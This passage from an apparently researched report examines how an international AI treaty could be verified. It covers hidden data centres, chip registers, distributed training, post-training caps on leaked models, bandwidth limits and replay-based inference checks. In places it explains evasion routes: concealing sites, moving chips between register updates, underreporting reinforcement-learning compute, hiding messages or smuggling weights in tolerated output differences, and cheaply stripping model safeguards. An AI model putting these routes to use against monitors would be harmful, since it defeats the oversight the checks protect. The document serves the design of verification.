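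Their other arguments concern the burden of searching. More than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 was for work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly turn up irrelevant ones, including some that run governments' classified networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the chips.

A state can do much of the search for buildings without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and measure heat. Electricity data can reveal a large unexplained load and allow a rough estimate of how much computing it supports. Customs records may show a country importing far more chips than its declared sites could use, and banks can flag large purchases of AI hardware. Each method has a known countermeasure. A state hiding a data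 centre can build it underground, release the heat into a large body of water, put it inside a power station, or pay through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues expect the methods to work better together than any one alone, because an operation that hides its heat may still leave payment records.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence suggests that smaller sites are harder to find with these methods. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. That equipment is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres, since just 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A program they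 cite for identifying data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Power data stops being useful at about the same scale. There are between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the load of about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit of detection near 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they warn that this figure rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

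All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme case of an underwater site for 100,000 and finds it technically feasible, but so slow and expensive that it would make sense only for someone whose main aim was concealment. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction. The finished site would be much harder to find, though maintenance visits might reveal it. Sites in mines and other underground spaces are easier to build in secret and easier to maintain than underwater ones.

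Satellites and power data provide an independent check on the largest sites, where a false declaration would do the most damage. For sites below about 10 MW, the parties depend mainly on tracing the chips themselves.

### How many chips are missing

That trail is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, which has tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from public sources. It matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to owners in China and classed the rest as belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. It has identified the buildings that house around three million chips, only 15% of the total.

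The 85% of chips that Epoch did not locate are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public evidence. A government could demand an answer from Microsoft or Alibaba within days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips, or about 5% of the stock, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

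Smuggling probably accounts for some of the gap. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have likely taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, but they give no calculation for the range. The network that US authorities broke up in 2025, with chips worth $160 million, would account for 0.5% to 5% of that total at the price used earlier. The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centres that it would declare under an agreement. But the other parties would have no sales records to check the declaration against, so if China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, they couldn't tell whether that was all of them.

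### Training across many small sites

Limits on the size of an undeclared cluster are of little use if someone can join many small clusters together. At every step of ordinary training, each machine processes part of the data and then exchanges its corrections to the weights with the other machines. For a model with 73 billion weights, one full set of corrections at 16 bits per weight is about 146 GB. A standard data-centre link of 400 Gbit/s carries that in about three seconds. At 25 Gbit/s it takes about 47 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

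This explains the draft's limit on connections. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), its researchers chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Ordinary people would not exceed the limit by accident, and it was supposed to make large-scale training impractical for anyone who stayed below it.

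Newer training methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything, and it compresses what it sends. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes part of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier runs in which start-ups trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. The largest published run that Rahman knows of is Covenant-72B, from 2026, with 72.7 billion weights and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The project compressed its exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The finished model matched Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, with substantially less training text.

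Covenant-72B used about half the computation at which the MIRI draft would ban a run, and it was far behind the best models of its year. Larger efforts would probably lose more of their useful computation. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that averaging many copies can leave between 15% and 90% of it, with the worst losses when there are many sites. His simulations nevertheless suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits using only sites too small to declare. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments they are based on, which used at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and he is more confident in the general finding than in the exact losses.

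Banning networks between the sites does not solve this, because inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the draft, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such an operation and require five times as many sites. It also argues that a network of tens of thousands of sites would need so many technicians that somebody would report it. That seems right for the largest training runs, but a run just above the size the draft allows would involve far fewer sites and people.

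*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if methods for spreading training over many sites keep improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites a broader objection from Mueller, a critic who thinks governing AI computing would mean controlling distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. Chip tracking partly addresses both concerns. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computation, so the violator needs more chips than a single data centre would, and a good register makes those chips harder to obtain. For this reason, Rahman ranks chip tracking among the strongest countermeasures, and thinks that limiting internet speed or monitoring traffic would probably fail. Chip tracking helps less if the violator doesn't need a large training run.

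### How a leak shortens the warning

Someone with leaked weights is in that position. The table compares two ways of breaking the MIRI draft's rules with uncounted chips. One is to train a model from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The other is to take a leaked model of that class and train it further until the run reaches the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Both columns assume the same working speed as the draft's calculations.

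| H100s missing from the count | Approximate power | 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch | 10²³ FLOP on a leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 200 years | 73 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 117 days | 3 hours |

Real runs would take longer, particularly in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating attempts rather than adjusting weights. But the gap between the columns is a factor of 1,000, too large for any plausible inefficiency to close. The first violation becomes practical at roughly the size where satellites start to be useful, while the hardware for the second fits in a shipping container.

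The parties can also work backwards from the warning time they want to the number of missing chips they could tolerate. For six months' warning of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run from scratch, they could lose track of about 6,400 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would raise the tolerable number to 64,000. If the concern is further training of a leaked model, they could lose track of only six H100s. No register will ever be that accurate, and the MIRI draft deliberately leaves groups of up to 16 chips unregistered.

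If the leaked model is already dangerous, there may be no warning. The limit on connections doesn't help either, since copies of a model can run on separate machines that never communicate.

Counting chips still helps limit new large training runs, and a register missing a few thousand chips remains useful for that purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They are describing the gradual effect of better algorithms and hardware, but a leak can have the same effect suddenly.

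Once a model's weights have been leaked or published, it becomes more important to track chips between register updates. A party that updates its register every 90 days could remove 100 chips from a declared data centre just after an update, train a leaked model on them for 12 days, and return them well before the next update. The register would be accurate on both update dates. Cameras and seals could reveal the removal on the day it happened, if someone was checking them.

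## Limiting further training of leaked models

Governments cannot stop people from running a model whose weights are public, but they may be able to stop them from making it much more capable. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and the cap covers any further training of a model older than the agreement. Scher and colleagues had published models in mind, but the cap would apply equally to a stolen one because it depends on when the developer made the model, not on how the current holder got it.

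For a large model, the cap rules out anything like a second pre-training. The draft estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Another 10²³ FLOP would add 2.5% to the first, 2% to the second, and about 0.15% to a model of GPT-5's size. However, a small amount of well-chosen training can have a larger effect than its share of the total suggests.

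Below the cap, the draft's requirements increase with the size of the run. Anyone may carry out a run under 10²² FLOP without reporting it. For runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the party must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, use only techniques on an approved list, and provide copies of the model on request. A company that adapts an open model for its customers could probably accept these requirements, but a state with a stolen model presumably couldn't, because complying would show inspectors what it had taken.

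The draft's definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they don't, someone could train a leaked model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, then train the result with the same amount again. Negotiators could prohibit this by capping the total training that a model and its descendants receive after the agreement takes effect, but inspectors would then need a way to tell which models descend from which.

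### A cluster just below the limit

An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the length of a run is:

days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 989 × 10¹² × share of top speed × 86,400)

The draft's times match the top-speed column below because the draft assumes half of an H100's top speed for 8-bit numbers, which equals its top speed for 16-bit numbers. A run that uses only 16-bit numbers will be slower, because training reaches only part of the top speed. Scher and Thiergart give 40% as an example.

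| Size of run | What the MIRI draft requires above it | 16 H100s at 100% | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and approval | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 183 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 5 years |

The limit on undeclared clusters therefore protects the ban on large training runs much better than it protects the post-training cap. Someone could break the cap in two and a half to six months using a cluster small enough to go undeclared. Lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents would extend this to five months to a year. Giving the post-training cap the same two-year margin as the ban on large training runs would require a limit of 1.6 H100-equivalents, and the parties would then have to register nearly every AI chip they could find.

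In declared data centres, inspectors can enforce the cap. Elsewhere, it depends on law and on the fear that an employee will reveal a violation. These deterrents still have some effect, because companies and universities that obey the law employ many of the people who know how to do this kind of training well. But post-training produces another file that can be shared, so after a public leak, a single violator can train the model past the cap and publish the new weights. Everyone else can then use them without breaking the training rule.

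### What post-training costs and what it gains

Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than any such cap would allow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) estimates the cost at a few hundred dollars, based on experiments with older models. The cap can therefore only be meant to prevent more ambitious training, such as teaching a leaked model to reason better or to work for longer as an autonomous agent.

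Developers do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which takes little compute at a small scale. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates the compute used to train a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics by two methods that mix the model's own attempts with worked solutions. The totals were 6.65 × 10¹⁹ and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap. Sixteen H100s running at the draft's assumed speed would do either in about an hour.

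Larger models need more compute per token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so the same amount of text would take roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still about a twentieth of the reporting threshold. The full limit of 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 340 billion tokens of reinforcement learning on that model, or 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A frontier developer may well want more than that for a general-purpose product, but public figures for the largest runs are scarce. Someone improving a leaked model at one kind of task could probably do a great deal within the limit.

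It is harder to say how much better the model would get. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning for its experiments and explicitly does not claim a general law across tasks, models and ways of giving feedback. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) finds that, for logic problems, the training needed grows as a power of the depth of reasoning. In one of its fits the power is about 2, so a problem twice as deep takes roughly four times the training, and ten times the training allows only about three times the depth. If other skills followed a similar curve, a cap would at some point hold a leaked model back, but nobody has plotted that curve for designing weapons or breaking into computer systems.

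The parties could measure how much a particular leaked model can be improved within the cap, instead of guessing. Once they have a reference copy, a verification body could use 10²³ FLOP to improve it in a secure data centre and then test the result. This would take 1,000 H100s a little over a day at the speed the draft assumes, though reinforcement learning would be slower. The draft already allows exceptions for safety evaluations. The result would be a lower bound, since others might find better methods.

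### What counts towards the cap

The total computation for reinforcement learning also depends on whether the count includes discarded attempts. Generating attempts takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training on them takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, as *SFT-then-RL* assumes in its count, generation makes up a quarter of the total. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* counts discarded attempts separately. By its formula, generation makes up more than half of the total if the developer keeps fewer than one token in three, and 77% if it keeps one in ten.

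The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks counts towards the run's size. A party that trained on one in ten of the tokens it generated, and reported only the compute used to update the weights, could carry out a run more than four times as large as it declared. A single sentence in the treaty could settle this, but inspectors would then have to distinguish the inference a site ran for training from the inference it ran for customers.

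### Limits on data flow between chips

In declared data centres, the parties could go beyond checking reports by connecting the chips so that they can run models but cannot easily train them. The MIRI draft gives its technical body the power to restrict connection speeds for this purpose, and Scher and Thiergart work through an example.

One worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group exchanges about 810 GB of corrections with the others in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second. A group that only runs the model needs to exchange only text, estimated at no more than 85 KB a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

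Scher and Thiergart assume that methods for training across many sites could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB a second, which is still about 150 times what the text requires. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 125 KB a second, which would leave room for the text but make training about 100 times slower, even with these methods.

Such a limit has practical drawbacks. At 125 KB a second, loading the model into a group's memory would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might be too large to transfer at all. But the paper rates the method's feasibility as high and estimates that it could be ready in under two years, because inspectors would mostly check cables and switches, using cameras and occasional visits. They would not need to see anybody's weights, data or code,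 so a leak would not affect the evidence.

It does affect how much the evidence is worth. The limit applies between groups, while the 128 chips inside a group keep their fast connections so that they can run large models efficiently. If the leaked model and the working data for training it fit in the group's memory, those 128 H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in 9 days at the speed the draft assumes, or 23 days at 40% of that speed. The limit therefore obstructs a run that needs thousands of chips, but hardly obstructs a post-training run that breaks the cap on a leaked model. Groups of 16 would raise the time to between 73 and 183 days, but would make inference slower and more expensive for the data centre's legitimate users.

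Scher and Thiergart also suggest that keeping chips in very small groups could show that a site is not running large models. They note that a server with eight H100s cannot run the 405-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. But at 4 bits, the weights take about 203 GB and fit on three chips, so the argument is weak if the operator is willing to use a compressed copy.

### When training looks like inference

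Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction further, because a site that generates attempts is running a model, and its traffic looks like that of any other site running one. The chips that generate attempts must send them to the chips that update the weights and occasionally receive an up-to-date copy of the model, but they do not need to exchange corrections at every step.

Training can spend far more time generating and scoring text than updating weights. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. To judge the suggestions for a single problem, the larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge scores each of them. In a representative step of about 413 seconds, answering and judging took 94% of the time and updating the weights took about 10 seconds. Few other methods are likely to be this extreme, since the experiment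 samples unusually heavily and updates only the small model. The share of time also differs from the share of operations, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Still, the experiment illustrates a concern that Scher and Thiergart raised in 2024, that limits on data flow might fail if most of the computation in training became inference.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, written after about a week's work, gives the most pessimistic estimate. It concludes that training "would hardly slow at all" under the inference checks prototyped so far, mainly because a developer could run the inference part of reinforcement learning on declared chips and the rest on a small hidden stock. Clymer thinks stricter checks, which would have to account for nearly everything the declared chips do, could probably gain at least a year, and that this might be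 enough time to develop better security features for the chips themselves. He makes no prediction for the case where AI systems are by then inventing new training methods quickly.

Clymer later became more optimistic, saying that he considered some of the stricter checks feasible at short notice and expected prototypes within months. One reader objected that re-running a rival's work would require the rival to share its weights. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside and pointed to research on keeping an essential part of the model private. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a model whose weights are already public. Another reader suggested inspecting companies' internal documents and banning new releases. Clymer accepted this as valid, though he had been looking for checks that hardware could enforce.

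His estimate concerns large training efforts, which need more chips than a violator can hide. A violator that only wants to train a leaked model past 10²³ FLOP may not need the declared chips at all, so even a perfect check on those chips would not show whether anyone had exceeded the cap.

### How a fixed cap loses its grip

Even if the parties enforce the cap everywhere, it weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years.

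| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | 16 H100s at 100% | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 610 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 203 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 68 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 23 days |

After three years, someone could use an undeclared cluster to train from scratch, within about a month, the kind of model that the draft is now meant to keep two years away. The run would use less compute than the draft allows for further training of an old model. After a little over four years, it would fall below the reporting threshold.

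Scher and colleagues set their 10²⁴ limit low partly as a buffer against this. The parties could also keep lowering the limit, but they would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate. A minimum of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 0.6 after three years, which is less than a single chip. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

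The threefold figure is a historical average for training models from scratch, and it may not hold for post-training. Progress also comes in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. It raises particular concern about a future innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because it might arrive with little warning. This would be the worst kind of innovation for leaked models, because it would increase what 10²³ FLOP can add to every copy already in circulation while the treaty's limit stayed the same.

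Because of this drift, Toh and Jain would use training computation only as a coarse first indicator of what a model can do and give more weight to tests for dangerous abilities. For a leaked model, that would mean repeating the tests as people find new methods of getting better results from the same file.

### Restricting research

To slow this progress, Article VIII of the draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into methods for training outside monitored sites. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit, and parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

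To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also see the code of every declared run above 10²² FLOP, where an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research.

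There are loose precedents for limiting further training. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and one suggestion is that money could also help limit the training of leaked models.

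The paper calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defends these as necessary. The objections are serious. Much of the relevant knowledge is already spread across private companies, and the paper estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It concedes that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. The legal basis for the restrictions is also uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional.

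A government could also abuse a system for tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal authority and shared international control would reduce the danger of abuse. That reply will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others will weigh a definite loss of scientific freedom against a risk they consider remote.

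A leak makes restrictions on AI research harder to enforce. Research on pre-training methods tends to need large experiments, which inspectors may be able to detect, but research on how to get more out of an existing model can begin with one copy of it and a few chips. Interviews with researchers will also not reveal any part of the work that the leaked model can do itself.

### Gains that need no training

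The post-training cap doesn't apply to improvements that leave the weights unchanged. The user can give a model better instructions, let it search the web or run programs, have several copies check each other's work, or allow it to reason for longer before it answers. The draft explicitly excludes prompting from the methods it counts as making a frontier model. Its notes would restrict research into better ways of running models, but not the use of known methods.

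A leaked model can solve more problems without further training if it makes repeated attempts and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. This works well for program code that either runs or fails, but much less well where checking an answer takes a laboratory and several weeks. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* tries to make the attempts more varied by giving the model a different idea to start from each time. This requires training a small model to supply the ideas, but running that model adds almost nothing to the computation needed to produce the answers.

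Longer reasoning uses chips every time, whereas the next user can copy a fine-tuned file for free. A person with eight chips can run a leaked model on one problem for a month, but cannot do the same for a thousand problems at once.

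## Checking which models run in declared data centres

After a leak, a state can still promise that its declared data centres run only models on an agreed list. Inspectors cannot confirm this by counting chips, because the same chips can run any model that fits in their memory. They need evidence of what the chips computed, which operators have good reason to withhold because it contains their customers' questions and often their own trade secrets.

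Baker and colleagues include three technical layers among their six. Security features inside the chips could sign statements about the work each chip did. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and sensors that measure signals such as power use would sit outside the chips, so inspectors could add them to existing hardware. (The remaining layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.)

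In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya designs a complete check around network taps and asks specialists for corrections. Cankaya advises against waiting for a chip that two rival states would both trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities in its silicon, and such a change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the two sides compare results.

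### From a request to a verdict

For a single request to a model, the check works like this:

1. Inspectors seal off a unit of perhaps a few hundred chips, so that everything entering or leaving it crosses a monitored cable.
2. A tap on the cable computes a hash of each small group of data packets, without interpreting them, and sends the hashes to both sides. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the tap sent out nothing else.
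3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a log that links it to particular requests, models, software and chips.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic and log entries into a secured room inside its own data centre.
5. The room holds at least three small computing clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, then replays the request with the weights and code named in the log.
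6. Each cluster checks that those weights and that code are on the permitted list. If the agreement also bans certain uses, it screens the text for them.
7. The clusters compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only which hashes passed.

The operator has to commit to its traffic before it knows which pieces the verifier will choose, and it can't later invent different traffic with the same hash. If it can't produce the original traffic for those pieces, it fails the check. If the originals are genuine but the replay gives a different answer, the log may be false or the equipment faulty, so the parties have to investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation open, but they matter because the check would do little to deter a state that could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

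The verifier may not fully trust its own fast chips. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer send the chips the inputs but withhold the answer the operator claims to have got. A sabotaged chip would then have to do the calculation because it would have no answer to copy.

Training is harder to monitor this way because most of the traffic stays on very fast networks inside the cluster. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that software built into the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The operator would have to produce a record of the training that led to those weights, and inspectors could check it by rerunning parts of the training. If the training had started from a leaked model, a verifier with a reference copy could also check the starting point.

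### Which parts exist

Nobody appears to have built the whole system. Its parts are at very different stages:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that capture traffic at Deutsche Börse's exchange in Frankfurt | A simple tap that hashes traffic and withstands attack by a state |
| Filters against messages hidden in traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version in fixed circuits |
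| Secured replay room | Nuclear inspection devices that analyse secret data and give a yes-or-no answer | A working room for AI records |
| Exact replay | Demonstrations of inference on several Nvidia chips | Training, and chips from other makers |
| Screening for forbidden uses | Early AI inspectors | Evidence that they resist deliberate deception |
| Checks of what is in memory | First experiments | A probe that can tell one server's memory from another's |
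| Compute accounting | An outline | A published and tested method |
| Weight snapshots | Shavit's proposal | Chip software that both sides trust |

Cankaya wants a system that parties could install within weeks or months, using parts already in production. That is a design requirement rather than a forecast. It seems safer to plan around Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to six years for a data centre that both sides trust.

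### How many records to replay

Replaying every request would take roughly as much computing as the data centre itself, so the verifier relies on samples. If a fraction *f* of the records are violations and the verifier replays *n* records chosen at random, then

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand is a violation, 3,000 replays give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of replays needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, provided the sample is a small part of the total, so 3,000 is enough for a million records or ten billion.

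The replays also take little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes an average record of 6,000 tokens, based on published usage data, and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Replaying the record takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about three seconds on an H100 at 40% of its top speed.

| Share of records that are violations | Replays for a 95% chance | Time on one H100 |
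|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 105 days |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that uses a noticeable part of its capacity for forbidden work, but it is nearly useless for detecting a few dangerous questions. If someone asks 20 such questions on a day when the site handles 10 million requests, replaying 3,000 requests has a 0.6% chance of finding any of them.

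The chance of catching a violation grows as more records are replayed. If one record in 100,000 is a violation, replaying 3,000 a day would give a 3% chance of catching one on the first day and a 59% chance within a month. That may be enough to deter a state that would lose far more from exposure than it could gain by cheating.

The formula assumes that the records are complete and that replaying a violation always exposes it. If replays expose only half of the violations they cover, the verifier needs twice as many replays.

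### Why replays do not match exactly

Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of products in an order that depends on its design, its software and the number of requests it handles together. A tiny difference can lead the model to choose a different token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input through a large model 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

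One solution is to accept small differences between the original run and the replay. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the operator saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects the largest numbers least, and each saved set takes only 258 bytes. In tests on different Nvidia chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in scale between the original and an honest replay. When the operator had secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did. With a limit of 38 such differences, the method raised no false alarms and caught every change tested.

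That perfect score probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Ong and colleagues chose their limits after analysing the errors in these tests. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, which is a serious weakness if inspectors need to catch quietly altered copies of a permitted model. Nor does their method show how the operator produced the text. An operator could write an answer with one model, run the permitted model over the finished text, and save the right numbers.

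*DiFR* closes this gap by checking how the model chose each token. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choices. More than 98% of tokens then match. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compressing only the model's working memory is a subtler change, and it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

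The results were worse when honest operators used different equipment. For one model with 30 billion weights, the natural variation between two types of Nvidia chip hid a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Another common software package produced differences about as large as some of the deliberate changes, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Their main experiments covered compression and sampling errors, not covertly fine-tuned models.

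Detection was measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be too high for a treaty. If 3,000 replays each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 30 honest records would look suspicious, alongside perhaps three real violations. The verifier would have to follow up every alarm with a more sensitive test, or require stronger evidence before raising an alarm and miss more violations.

Accepting small differences also lets an operator hide messages in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator that smuggles out a model's weights this way. The paper proposes a check that limits the smuggling and evaluates it on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. An operator has no need to smuggle out weights that are already public, but it could use the same method to send out the results of work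 it never recorded.

### Exact replay

Cankaya argues that most of these differences are not random. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit as long as they used the same type of chip, weights, software, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together at each step. Two chips of the same type also gave the same results. Some compressed models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, were exceptions because their software lets several additions finish in an unpredictable order.

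If the operator records those five things, the verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test, on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. A verdict could then be a simple pass or fail. Cankaya estimates that about 30 ordinary processors could replay roughly 3,200 records a day, including a rough allowance for the extra work of imitation.

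These results cover inference on Nvidia chips, not training. A complete record needs more than the five items, which leave out how the software picks tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many others, such as the exact prompt, the order of requests and the state of the random-number generator. It warns that a replay can still differ if an operation is unpredictable or the two systems are not equivalent.

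Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will have to tolerate small differences in replayed outputs wherever operators mix chips and software. An agreement could avoid much of this by requiring declared data centres to use software that reproduces outputs exactly. Some software already gives the same answer however many requests a chip processes together. An early version reduced output by about 20%, though DeepSeek claims that its newer version reduces it very little.

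### Chip-hours missing from the records

Replaying 3,000 honest records says nothing about a job that the operator never recorded. Taps help if the job sends data across a monitored cable, but a hidden training run could stay inside the sealed unit for weeks. Compute accounting tries to find such work by comparing what the chips could have done with what the records show:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours the recorded work needed

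A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the recorded work needed 21,600, the remaining 2,400 are equivalent to 100 chips running around the clock. That is enough to post-train a leaked model up to the MIRI draft's post-training cap in 12 days.

Verifiers would struggle to estimate how many chip-hours honest work needs. Chips can spend most of their time waiting for data, as they did in OpenInfer's measurements. If the verifier looked only at arithmetic, an operator could therefore blame nearly any excess chip-hours on inefficiency. Cankaya suggests simulating the site's memory, data movement and arithmetic together, then comparing the result with the number of tokens the site produced. The overview outlines this method only briefly and refers to related work that is not yet public.

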